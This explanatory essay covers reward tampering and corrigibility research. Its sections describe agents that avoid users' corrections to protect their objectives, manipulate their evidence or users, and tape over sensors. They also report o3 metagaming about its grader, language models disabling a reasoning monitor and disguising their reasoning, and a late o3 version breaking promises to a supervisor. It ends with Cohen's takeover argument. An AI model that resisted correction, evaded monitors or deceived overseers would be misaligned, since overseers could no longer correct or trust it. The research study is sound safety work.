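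Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either −1 or +1, and flips when the agent stands on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with the parameters reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. The designers hope the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on the parameter tiles.

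The table shows the reward per step for three arrangements, supposing that the goal area has room for everything.

| In the goal area | Initial function | Intended function | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| All three objects | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each design would do.

| Agent | Function that scores a future step | Behaviour |
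|---|---|---|
| Standard | The one in force at that step | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything |
| Realistic | The one in force now | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | The one in force now | Passes the user, gathers diamonds |
| Direct learner | The intended one, as far as it can tell | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that safe behaviour would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

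The standard agent is hedonistic. A single step on the diamond tile lets it turn a reward of −1 into +1, after which every object earns a point. If it has already passed the user, it can step on the rock tile instead. The detour takes time, so it is worthwhile only if enough of the episode remains.

The realistic agent plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do at each step under each possible function. It therefore knows that if it visited the user, it would then push the diamond into the goal area and keep the rocks out. Its present function gives that outcome −1 per step, compared with 2 for having two rocks in the goal area, so it walks around the user.

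### An agent that overlooks its own change of mind

The TI-ignoring agent, called the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper on self-modification, plans as though its present function will choose all its later actions. "TI" stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that the agent's preferred plan changes when its function does. The agent might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then drag them out again to make room for diamonds. A realistic agent would foresee this reversal and try to prevent it, but a TI-ignoring agent does not take it into account, so it sees no disadvantage in passing the user.

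The agent also sees no benefit in having its function changed. It reaches the user only because the user happens to stand on its direct route down from the starting tile to the rocks. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks until somebody came to it. It would also walk over any parameter tile on its direct route. This indifference looked like a defect when the danger was an accidental edit. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

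The training algorithm may determine whether an agent is TI-ignoring or realistic before a designer makes that choice. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best-looking action at every later step, whether or not it really does. Drawing on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce realistic ones.

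Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, reaches a similar indifference by compensating the agent for the change. When a signal tells the agent to switch from utility function u to utility function v, it adopts

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

leaving out constants from earlier switches. Suppose 20 steps remain in the grid once the objects are in place. By its initial function, the agent expects 2 × 20 = 40 from rocks. After the correction it would expect 1 × 20 = 20 from diamonds. The formula subtracts that 20 and adds the 40, so the agent expects 40 whether or not the correction arrives, and gains nothing by blocking it or hurrying it along. The two added terms are constants once the switch has happened, so they don't affect the agent's choices, and it then pursues diamonds as keenly as if it had always wanted them.

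Armstrong points out that an agent with this indifference will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It may also fail to maintain the equipment that delivers the signal, or build other agents that lack it.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The results for the realistic and TI-ignoring agents depend on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails when an agent edits its code to impress a rival, as in Omohundro's revenge example. Suppose a second machine in the grid helps only agents whose diamond parameter is +1. Then even a TI-ignoring agent has a reason to step on the diamond tile, because it ignores only how the new parameter would affect its own later choices.

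They also assume that the function is uninformative, meaning that seeing it gives no clue to how the world will behave. If this assumption fails, a realistic agent might change its function just to see whether the user's reaction reveals something useful. A TI-ignoring agent avoids the problem because it plans as though it will never see its later functions.

Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning it scores the state of the world and not the parameters in force at the time. A rule that gave an extra point whenever the rock parameter was +1 would send the agent back to the rock tile after every correction. Omohundro's agent, whose goal is for its stored utility function to equal zero, fails in the same way.

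Under all three assumptions, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its function is to preserve it. For a TI-ignoring agent, privacy and a state-based function are enough to remove any reason to influence the function. Everitt and colleagues admit that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much a failure matters.

### Learning what the user wants

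A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but never seeks or prepares for them. The direct learner both seeks them and prepares for them. At least in concept, it has no implemented function to protect. It assumes there is an intended function, treats what the user says or does as evidence about that function, and maximises the reward it expects the function to give.

Suppose the agent in the grid thinks the designers are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it never asks, gathering both rocks is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 per step, and gathering the diamond is also worth 0. If it asks first, it will earn 2 per step when the answer is rocks and 1 when the answer is diamonds, an average of 1.5, so it goes to the user as soon as it can.

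This calculation scores each future using what the agent will have learned by then. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against the tempting shortcut of scoring every future with a best guess based on the evidence so far. With a guess of even odds, the diamond and the rocks are both worth 0 before and after the visit, so the agent would have no reason to ask.

Armstrong uses an example from a comedy sketch to show what can go wrong. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cake and death are equally likely to be what it should value, and it can ask which is right. If it scores the future with its present values, asking leads half the time to one cake, worth 0.5, and half the time to three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and gets 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Scoring each outcome by the values the agent will hold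 at the time fixes the error, because asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.

The repair creates another problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be cake, but its rule for updating values keeps cake and death at even odds until somebody tells it. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would lead to three deaths, still worth 1.5. The agent again avoids the question, this time because it can foresee the answer. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to be told that cake was right.

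### When the agent can steer the answer

If an agent that reasons correctly about facts knows what it will believe tomorrow, it should believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give each candidate utility function. The agent can still learn a great deal by asking, since an answer might move the probability of the cake utility function from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but it can't know in advance which.

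Even this rule leaves a gap. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option will be easy, and someone reliable is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. By symmetry, cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, which satisfies the rule. But the news lowers the number of cakes or deaths the agent expects to produce from 1.5 to 1, so it would prefer not to be told. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay fixed given any further fact, such as which option is easy. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to design an agent that meets this requirement, or whether the requirement is too strict to be useful.

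*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) names two such conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't shift its conclusions on average, and uninfluenceable if it learns about some fact that the agent's actions can't affect. Riggable processes are the worst, because an agent with one may accept a guaranteed loss under every candidate reward function to push its learning in a convenient direction. If a process is unriggable but the agent can still influence it, the agent may be able to reverse what it learns. Suppose the agent in the grid installs a device that swaps "rocks" and "diamonds" in everything the user says. If both answers were equally likely before, they still are, so the average hasn't changed. But the agent will now gather whichever one the user didn't want, and it benefits if the user tends to want the one that is harder to fetch.

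The direct learner is uninfluenceable because the intended function was fixed before the agent took its first step. Its actions can change only how much it knows about that function. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like the three above, the agent's one possible reason to influence the user's messages is to make them more informative. They don't find this wholly reassuring, since an agent that wants more information might interrogate the user by force.

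The designer has to supply a prior, which is the probability that each candidate function is the intended one before any evidence arrives, and a likelihood, which is the probability of each message if a given function were the intended one. The likelihood is harder to get right because the agent never observes the intended function, so it can't check from experience how the user's words relate to it. One suggestion is to model the user as someone who usually, but not always, picks the better action. That model doesn't describe a user whom the agent has deceived or bribed, or a message that the agent has forged. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that if the agent learns by asking a parent, somebody must first define "asking" and "parent".

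An agent with the wrong likelihood may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A user who says "stop" would then be unable to correct it, much like the owner of a robot that guards its code against changes.

### Asking what the user would have said

In the counterfactual design, the designer specifies a safe policy instead of the likelihood. This policy is a fixed, unambitious way of behaving that lets the user decide without interference. The agent scores its plans with the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start.

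To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts what the plan would lead to and infers from the whole predicted sequence what the user probably intends. It then simulates an alternative history in which it followed the safe policy, and notes which reward function the user installs there. It applies that function to the future it predicted for the real plan. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the user in the real world, because the user in the alternative history is unaffected.

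In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user updates the parameters, it can predict that this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds. It then gathers diamonds without needing to visit the user.

This works only if the user reacts to events in a stable way that the agent can learn, and that is the same in the real and alternative histories. The agent may also ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. Suppose the user sees the agent scratch the floor with a diamond and tells it to stop gathering diamonds. In the alternative history, the agent stood beside the user all day and never damaged the floor, so the user never gave that order. The agent may therefore keep gathering diamonds.

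Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn its objective by one of the two uninfluenceable methods, but would be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning method. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the method with a rule that always returned the current objective function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist.

### Reward as evidence

In the 2016 paper that compared reward maximisers with utility agents, Everitt and Hutter propose a third design, value reinforcement learning. People control the agent by sending rewards, as usual, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. In the single-action notation used earlier, an action is worth

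V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

Here C(u | s, r) is the probability that u is the true utility function, given that the agent received reward r in state s. The sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate functions.

On its own, this changes nothing. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value is exactly what an ordinary reward maximiser would calculate, and they show how the agent misbehaves with a chess example. The agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and can set its reward sensor to show whatever it likes. It considers two utility functions:

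| | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent will become certain that u₂ is the true function, and it will have achieved the best possible score under u₂. This plan is worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0. The agent has manipulated its evidence to favor the function that is easier to satisfy.

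Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. The agent has two ways to predict its reward in a state. It can use its model of the world, sensors included, or it can ask what the candidate utility functions would give to that state, weighted by their probabilities. If nobody has interfered with the sensor, the predictions should agree. If the sensor is stuck at 1, the model predicts 1 with certainty while the candidate functions still disagree. The agent may take only those actions after which the predictions match in every state that might result. They prove that the value then reduces to

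V(a) = Σ P(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The reward no longer appears, and C(u) is the probability the agent gave to u before acting. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards that arrive, but it can't plan to receive a convenient one. Everitt and Hutter give the analogy that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't make you believe there is milk in it, though seeing the milk should.

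A toy test of the design used 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. One setting showed the reward accurately, one reversed every reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The restricted agent calculated probabilities for ten candidate utility functions, and in most versions of the experiment its rule allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

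With this method, the designer doesn't have to list forbidden acts or read the agent's internal description of the world, but does need candidate functions with probabilities that match the agent's predictions whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy problem, Everitt and Hutter obtained these from two well-chosen states in which they knew the sensor was accurate. How to obtain them for a realistic range of functions is an open question, as is how to extend the method from a single action to a sequence. The rule can also permit some delusions. In the chess example, it allows a sensor that swaps 1 and −1, much like the device that swaps "rocks" and "diamonds". Everitt and Hutter rely on the agent having no incentive to use such a delusion and being unlikely to tamper by accident.

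### The easy problem and the hard problem

Abram Demski divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser solves the easy problem, in which designers can write down a function that scores what the agent observes. In the hard problem, they can't write that function down. For example, they may want the agent to satisfy a person but can only give it some way of referring to what that person wants.

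An agent told to satisfy a person can do so by making the person easier to satisfy, just as a reward maximiser can tamper with the box that computes its reward. Dewey's remedy for the reward maximiser was to move the box into the planner, but nobody can do that with a person. One proposal is to treat the person as the box anyway, and have the agent take the actions that the person would approve of now. Demski sees this as an attempt to turn the hard problem of preventing manipulation of a person into the easy one of preventing tampering with a box. He found no equally clean solution for agents that have to infer what people want.

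Uncertainty about the objective can turn the easy problem into the hard one. An agent that knows its utility function can calculate the score of any future, and nothing it does will change the result. An agent that is unsure has to estimate the score. If its actions can affect the estimate, or if the definition of the function depends on what the agent chooses, it can again make its objective easier to satisfy. Armstrong's agent does this by not asking about cake, and the chess agent by losing on purpose. In Demski's case of an imagined ideal society, the agent's influence is purely logical, since no message passes between it and the society. *The Pointers Problem* lists this difficulty separately from those of learning human values and translating them into the agent's own concepts. Even after designers have solved those two, an agent that is told to maximise human values and is still unsure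 what they are may have perverse incentives.

One commentator on value learning suggests a quick test, which is to ask whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a button that rewrites its user's brain. A direct learner with a correct likelihood would not, because it knows that a rewritten brain provides no evidence of what the designers intended. It might if its likelihood treated every answer as accurate. A counterfactual agent gains nothing by pressing the button if its safe policy doesn't press it.

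Demski also divides the problem of faked observations into an easy and a hard version. Model-based utility functions like Hibbard's solve the easy one. The hard one remains because no real model is perfect, and it is hard to guarantee that the agent will avoid delusions its model fails to represent.

### Newer designs

For many years, researchers rarely tested these proposals in systems that learn. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies current-RF optimisation to ordinary reinforcement learning by treating each new experience as a possible change to the agent. When the agent receives a reward that differs from what it expected, it trains two copies of itself for a while, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores the behaviour of both copies with its present estimates of reward and value,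 and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

They tested the method on a version of rocks and diamonds in which each diamond earns 1 per step and each rock loses 1, but a switch makes a rock appear to earn 10. The agent first trained in a grid without the switch. An ordinary learner exploited the switch once it was available. The new method rejected the experiences that led towards doing so and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The same held in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. The comparison needed more than one training step, because by the time one step visibly changes behaviour, the agent already estimates that the hack is better.

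The check accounts for only part of the method's success. A simpler method, which dropped the check and kept using the reward estimates from early training, also matched the ideal agent in five of the seven tasks. Both methods start with data free of hacks, and without it the checked agent did no better than an ordinary learner. In a task with a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato, the checked agent succeeded only when the experimenters gave it a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket.

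Their grid also differs from the original in that the agent learns the right function before it encounters the tampering, whereas the agent of Everitt and colleagues starts with the wrong function and encounters the correction later. If the early training had rewarded rocks, the check would probably have rejected the user's correction for the same reason it rejected the switch. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting estimate can entrench bad preferences. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that a learning agent can guard an objective, but they do not show whether the agent would let anyone improve it.

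To keep an agent open to correction, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single objective with five, including deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch and telling the truth. The task reward comes last, and no amount of it can outweigh a loss on the others. The difficulty then lies in learning accurate measures of deference and truthfulness, since an agent might satisfy the measures in unintended ways.

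Hudson alters the objective itself. He first gives the agent a free way to refuse any update, so that it has no reason to spend effort on avoiding one. He then rewards each action according to what it would have been worth, by the original objective, if the agent had refused. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward = Q(action, refuse) + δ if it accepts

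Q is the action's long-run value under the original objective. The new agent doesn't look beyond this one reward, because Q already accounts for the future.

We can try the method on the original grid, with 20 steps left after the objects are in place, a detour around the user that adds two steps, and δ set to 1.

| Plan | Value by the initial function | Reward after Hudson's change |
|---|---|---|
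| Pass the user, refuse the update | 40 | 40 |
| Pass the user, accept the update | −20 | 41 |
| Walk around the user, refuse | 36 | 36 |
| Walk around the user, accept | 36 | 37 |

The agent passes the user and accepts the correction. It wouldn't make a special trip to be corrected, because the bonus is for being willing to accept an update, not for receiving one. Hudson contrasts this with rewarding an agent for each update, which can lead it to provoke updates. In one of his experiments, an agent given large rewards for updates often ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for fruit that would trigger an update.

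The timing of the reward also matters. The agent receives it after choosing an action but before carrying the action out, so an edit to the reward function comes too late to raise the reward for making that edit. Hudson proves this removes the incentive to tamper even if the agent has come to value the reward itself, provided it still looks only one reward ahead. However, an agent that could block updates without giving anything up would have no reason not to, so designers must make sure that blocking them always has some downside for the agent. Another weakness is that in any complex setting the agent has to learn Q, and what it learns may be wrong.

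Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by putting the altered goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They had information about a monitor that would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the goal was simply to pass and the models also had information on how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the altered goal they did so 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. This is evidence that the models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, which is easier than acquiring it through training. They still exploited the tests in roughly nine cases out of ten, about as often as before, because passing remained part of the altered goal.

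## Would an agent trained on rewards come to want the reward itself?

Unlike the cleaning robot, many learning systems have no planner that maximises reward. They start as a neural network that acts more or less at random, and a training program uses rewards to adjust the network until it acts well. The theorems about hedonistic and realistic agents assume that the agent has a given objective, so we can't use them to work out whether the trained network would want a high reward, clean floors or something else.

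A planner predicts the number that get_reward() returns and tries to maximise it. A training program instead uses that number as a multiplier to determine how far to change the network's weights, the stored numbers that turn the network's inputs into actions.

### A policy that never reads its reward

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, shows the second role clearly. In situation s, the network picks an action a with probability π(a | s). The training program waits to see the total reward G that follows, and then changes the weights θ by the rule

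θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which moving the weights raises the probability of action a in situation s. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps each step short. A large positive G makes the action much more probable, and a negative G makes it less probable.

The network receives only s. The training program reads G, does the multiplication and writes the new weights. If the owner deleted get_reward() after training, the robot would vacuum exactly as before. Rewards would have produced its habits, but it would not need to represent reward.

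Suppose the robot makes one choice per episode, to clean for a reward of 0.6 or to edit get_reward() for a reward of 1. Let p be the probability that it chooses the edit, and let a single weight w be the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). REINFORCE then changes w as follows:

after an edit: w increases by α × 1 × (1 − p)

after cleaning: w decreases by α × 0.6 × p

If p starts at one in a million, 10,000 episodes will contain 0.01 edits on average, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the robot never tries one, even though an edit would earn more reward than cleaning. With α at 0.1, those 10,000 episodes of cleaning lower p by only about 0.06 per cent.

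A single lucky try wouldn't change much either, raising w by 0.1 and p from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. The average update does favour the edit, because 1 is more than 0.6, but at this rate the robot would need roughly 25 million episodes before it edited as often as it cleaned. If the edited routine went on supplying the rewards in later episodes, every action would earn 1, so the average update would be zero and training would stop favouring any action.

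The size of the reward matters a lot. A single edit that returned 138 would raise p to about a half, and one that returned a million would make the edit practically certain from then on. Some training programs limit how far one update can move the policy, which would make these increases smaller. The example also leaves out generalisation. A real network uses the same weights in many situations, so training on other tasks could make the edit more likely before the robot had ever tried it.

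### Turner's case

AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew on the second role to argue, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that training with rewards would not normally produce an agent whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

In one thought experiment, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing facts about trash, cans and its own arm. Pressing the button strengthens the trash-related computations that led to the action. Later the robot learns that the button adjusts its weights, and considers pressing the button itself. Its decision will come from the computations that training has strengthened so far, which are about trash and give it no reason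 to press the button.

If the robot can foresee that pressing the button would make it keen to press it again, it can also foresee that it would then put away less trash, which may give it a reason not to press. A realistic agent reasons the same way about an edit to its objective, but this robot got its objective from training rather than from a designer who wrote it down.

Turner thinks that the fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that it should produce agents that seek high reward, because the same argument would support other aims equally well. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the goal. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly care about other things. Turner also rejects arguments based on theorems that some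 learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Those theorems apply only if the agent tries everything, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner conceded that AIXI would wirehead, because it maximises reward by construction. He also granted that some people seem to value reward for its own sake, and he expected trained agents to value it too, though less than other things. He accepted that if an agent was already thinking about reward when it received some, the reward would strengthen those thoughts and could turn the agent into a reward optimiser. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world.

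Alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected that, in a system that understands the world well, choosing whatever seems likely to bring reward would tend to outperform completing the task, so training would gradually favour it. The only exception would be a reward function that matched the task perfectly. The robot's reward function doesn't, because its camera never sees the dust under the sofa. A robot that wants reward skips that dust and scores a little more in every episode than one that wants a clean house and spends time cleaning there.

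This argument is stronger than any that relies on the robot stumbling on the edit, because the edit is so rare that REINFORCE almost never reinforces it. Quintin Pope, another commenter, made the same point about untried actions in general. But the sofa comes up every day. A policy could learn to follow the reward from thousands of small discrepancies like this one, then apply what it had learned to an edit it had never tried. Steve Byrnes, who agreed with Turner on much of this, replied that other features of the training method, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, could still favour a policy that scores slightly less.

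### Turner and Demski on what feedback can do

Turner made a similar complaint about Dewey, who had written that reinforcement learners maximise expected reward by definition. Turner told Abram Demski that this was wrong about such agents in general, and that the division into easy and hard wireheading problems rested partly on the same mistake. He thought designers should ask which sequence of rewards would strengthen the values they want.

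Demski agreed that Dewey's definition wrongly explained why wireheading is a concern. His own explanation was that no feedback can penalise a system specifically for this mistake. Suppose training could produce two equally competent networks, one that tracks the state of the floor and one that tracks the process that sends the rewards. The second predicts the rewards at least as well as the first because it accurately models where they come from, so it is right whenever the two disagree about what will be rewarded.

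*Reward Function Design* gives an everyday version of the problem, in which a penalty for lying looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying. It argues that the AI would end up wanting to avoid getting caught, since the reward function will miss lies that are sneaky enough.

Demski claims that feedback can't rule out a reward-seeker, which is weaker than predicting that training will produce one. If both networks behave identically in training, the rewards don't favour either one, so something else must determine which one emerges. Turner suggested that the order of events could determine this. If the agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, then by the time it learns about rewards it may already be acting so well that further updates hardly change it. Updates become similarly small in the two-action example, where another episode of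 cleaning changes w by only 0.00000006 once the robot is almost certain to clean.

Demski disagreed, with low confidence. Some theoretical work on large networks suggests that their weights move so little during training that an example has about the same effect whether it comes early or late. If so, all the candidate motives are in a sense present from the start, and arriving first gives a motive little advantage. He thought this might describe language models better than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

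Turner answered that this argument would also imply false conclusions. Suppose an AI that already cares about diamonds finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero. No later reward can then make it care about anything else, so the order in which it learns things clearly matters. He also doubted that agents contain rival hypotheses about the source of reward for training to select among, since the training rule only makes rewarded actions more likely.

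The learning-rate example works for an agent that can interfere with its own training, but it doesn't show that order matters for a network that can't. Demski was open to the idea that fixing some values early could prevent failures, though he had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing so. He also defended the more theoretical work that Turner had criticised, arguing that a trainer who first tried to define the desired behaviour would be more likely to notice that a system penalised only for tampering with circuits could still manipulate people.

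### An agent that runs the experiment

Some systems learn to predict reward and choose actions by searching for the highest prediction. Reward trains the predictor in these systems and is also what the planner maximises, so Turner's argument about REINFORCE doesn't directly apply to them.

Even so, such a planner wouldn't necessarily edit its code. Suppose the robot learns to predict reward from pairs of camera frames and scores, all recorded while it was cleaning normally. When it imagines making the edit, it pictures a dirty floor, which its predictor scores low, so it leaves get_reward() alone, much as it would if its designers had chosen current-RF optimisation. But this protection could vanish quickly. One accidental edit might teach the predictor that a dirty floor can come with a reward of 1, and the planner could use that fact at the next step, whereas a REINFORCE robot would have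 needed millions of episodes.

The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues concerns a more capable planner, one that would look for this fact on purpose. Its designers leave it to work out from the rewards what its goal is. The cleaning robot might consider two explanations of its rewards so far:

- The reward depends on how clean the floor is.
- The reward depends on how clean the floor looks in the camera frame.

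Both explanations fit everything that happened while the robot cleaned without tampering with its camera, but the robot can test which is right by taping the photograph over the lens. If the floor is dirty, the reward will stay low under the first explanation and jump to 1 under the second.

The robot risks little by experimenting compared with what it might gain. With γ at 0.9, cleaning for ever is worth 6. If the second explanation is true, the photograph is worth 9, as before. If the first is true, suppose the robot loses two steps and then goes back to cleaning, which is worth 4.86. Experimenting then has a higher expected value than cleaning if the robot gives the second explanation a probability above about 28 per cent. With γ at 0.99, a probability of 3 per cent is enough, because later rewards count for more.

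In this case the reward does jump to 1, because get_reward() uses the frame. The robot drops the first explanation and keeps the photograph. If its owner notices and starts sending low rewards by hand, the robot can still explain what it observes by the signal alone. It has learned that the signal falls when she sees the photograph, so it should stop her from seeing it. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this explanation, because the agent learns about its goal only through that signal.

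Michael Cohen, the first author, discussed the premises in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He lists six assumptions and says they imply that a sufficiently advanced agent with long-term plans would cause everyone to die. He assigns a probability to each assumption, aiming to show that the chance of this is above 35 per cent.

Much of the argument is about how the agent learns. The agent must think of both explanations, start without a strong bias against the second, understand the value of experiments, and lose little by running this one. The rest is about what the agent can do. It must be able to take control of its reward and defeat people who try to stop it.

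One objection is that an agent can learn about the world without learning what to want. A network that already wants clean floors could use rewards to find out how its camera and owner behave, without treating the rewards as evidence about its goal. It would get the same result from the photograph experiment but have no use for it. One reply in the discussion was that an agent may pursue reward deliberately even if it does so for some deeper reason. A game-playing agent that uses its rewards to work out what counts as success, and then pursues success, still satisfies the assumptions about learning.

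The reply is correct about that agent, but the objection concerns agents that don't update their idea of success this way, such as Turner's trash robot. That robot might also refuse to run the experiment if it could foresee that a burst of reward would change what it cares about. Cohen and colleagues' argument is strong for systems that take their goals from reward, but much weaker for networks that reward has merely shaped. Researchers can partly determine by experiment whether a given network takes its goals from reward.

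### Language models that reason about their graders

Large language models are a hard case for both sides. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train them to predict enormous amounts of text, some of which discusses rewards, tests and graders (the automated processes that score a model's answers). A model therefore starts reinforcement learning already able to think about its reward, and training can strengthen such thoughts if they help it score well. Turner allowed that reward-seeking could arise this way, but said he had not yet tried to analyse models that start with this ability.

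OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 partly by reinforcement learning on tasks meant to improve its abilities. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI studied versions of the model saved during this stage, before any safety training. They read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer, and looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt.

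Metagaming became more common as training went on, in tests of both ability and alignment. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. In another scenario, the version from late in training wrote that it had to decide what to tell a safety board in order to "maximize final reward".

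Such reasoning doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. The share of misaligned actions in that second scenario ended close to where it had started, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks. Nor did later safety training have a consistent effect:

| Scenario | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
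| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the fall in the first row means that the model learned to act well for good reasons or that it learned not to write its reasons down.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's behaviour might not match what it writes about its grader, and it might act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore tests whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes in this way.

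The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can recognise this as a test. One wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it was seeking a good grade even when it sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader likes. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

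Changing one belief wasn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too. They therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style f and that users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. Their measure is

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is how often the first copy uses style f, R₂ is how often the second copy does, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

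They first checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of o3 from one stage of training, using harmless choices such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over the users, the leadership and an invented EU law grew during training. Gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others.

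The same method gave a more worrying result when the choice involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences are swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
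|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was already breaking its promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, but the leadership's wishes did little to restrain it when the grader rewarded something else. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

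Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader about pleasing graders.

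These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, that reward would be at most a minor motive for a trained model. They fit well with Christiano's expectation and with Turner's remark that thoughts about reward get stronger when they lead to reward. But the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

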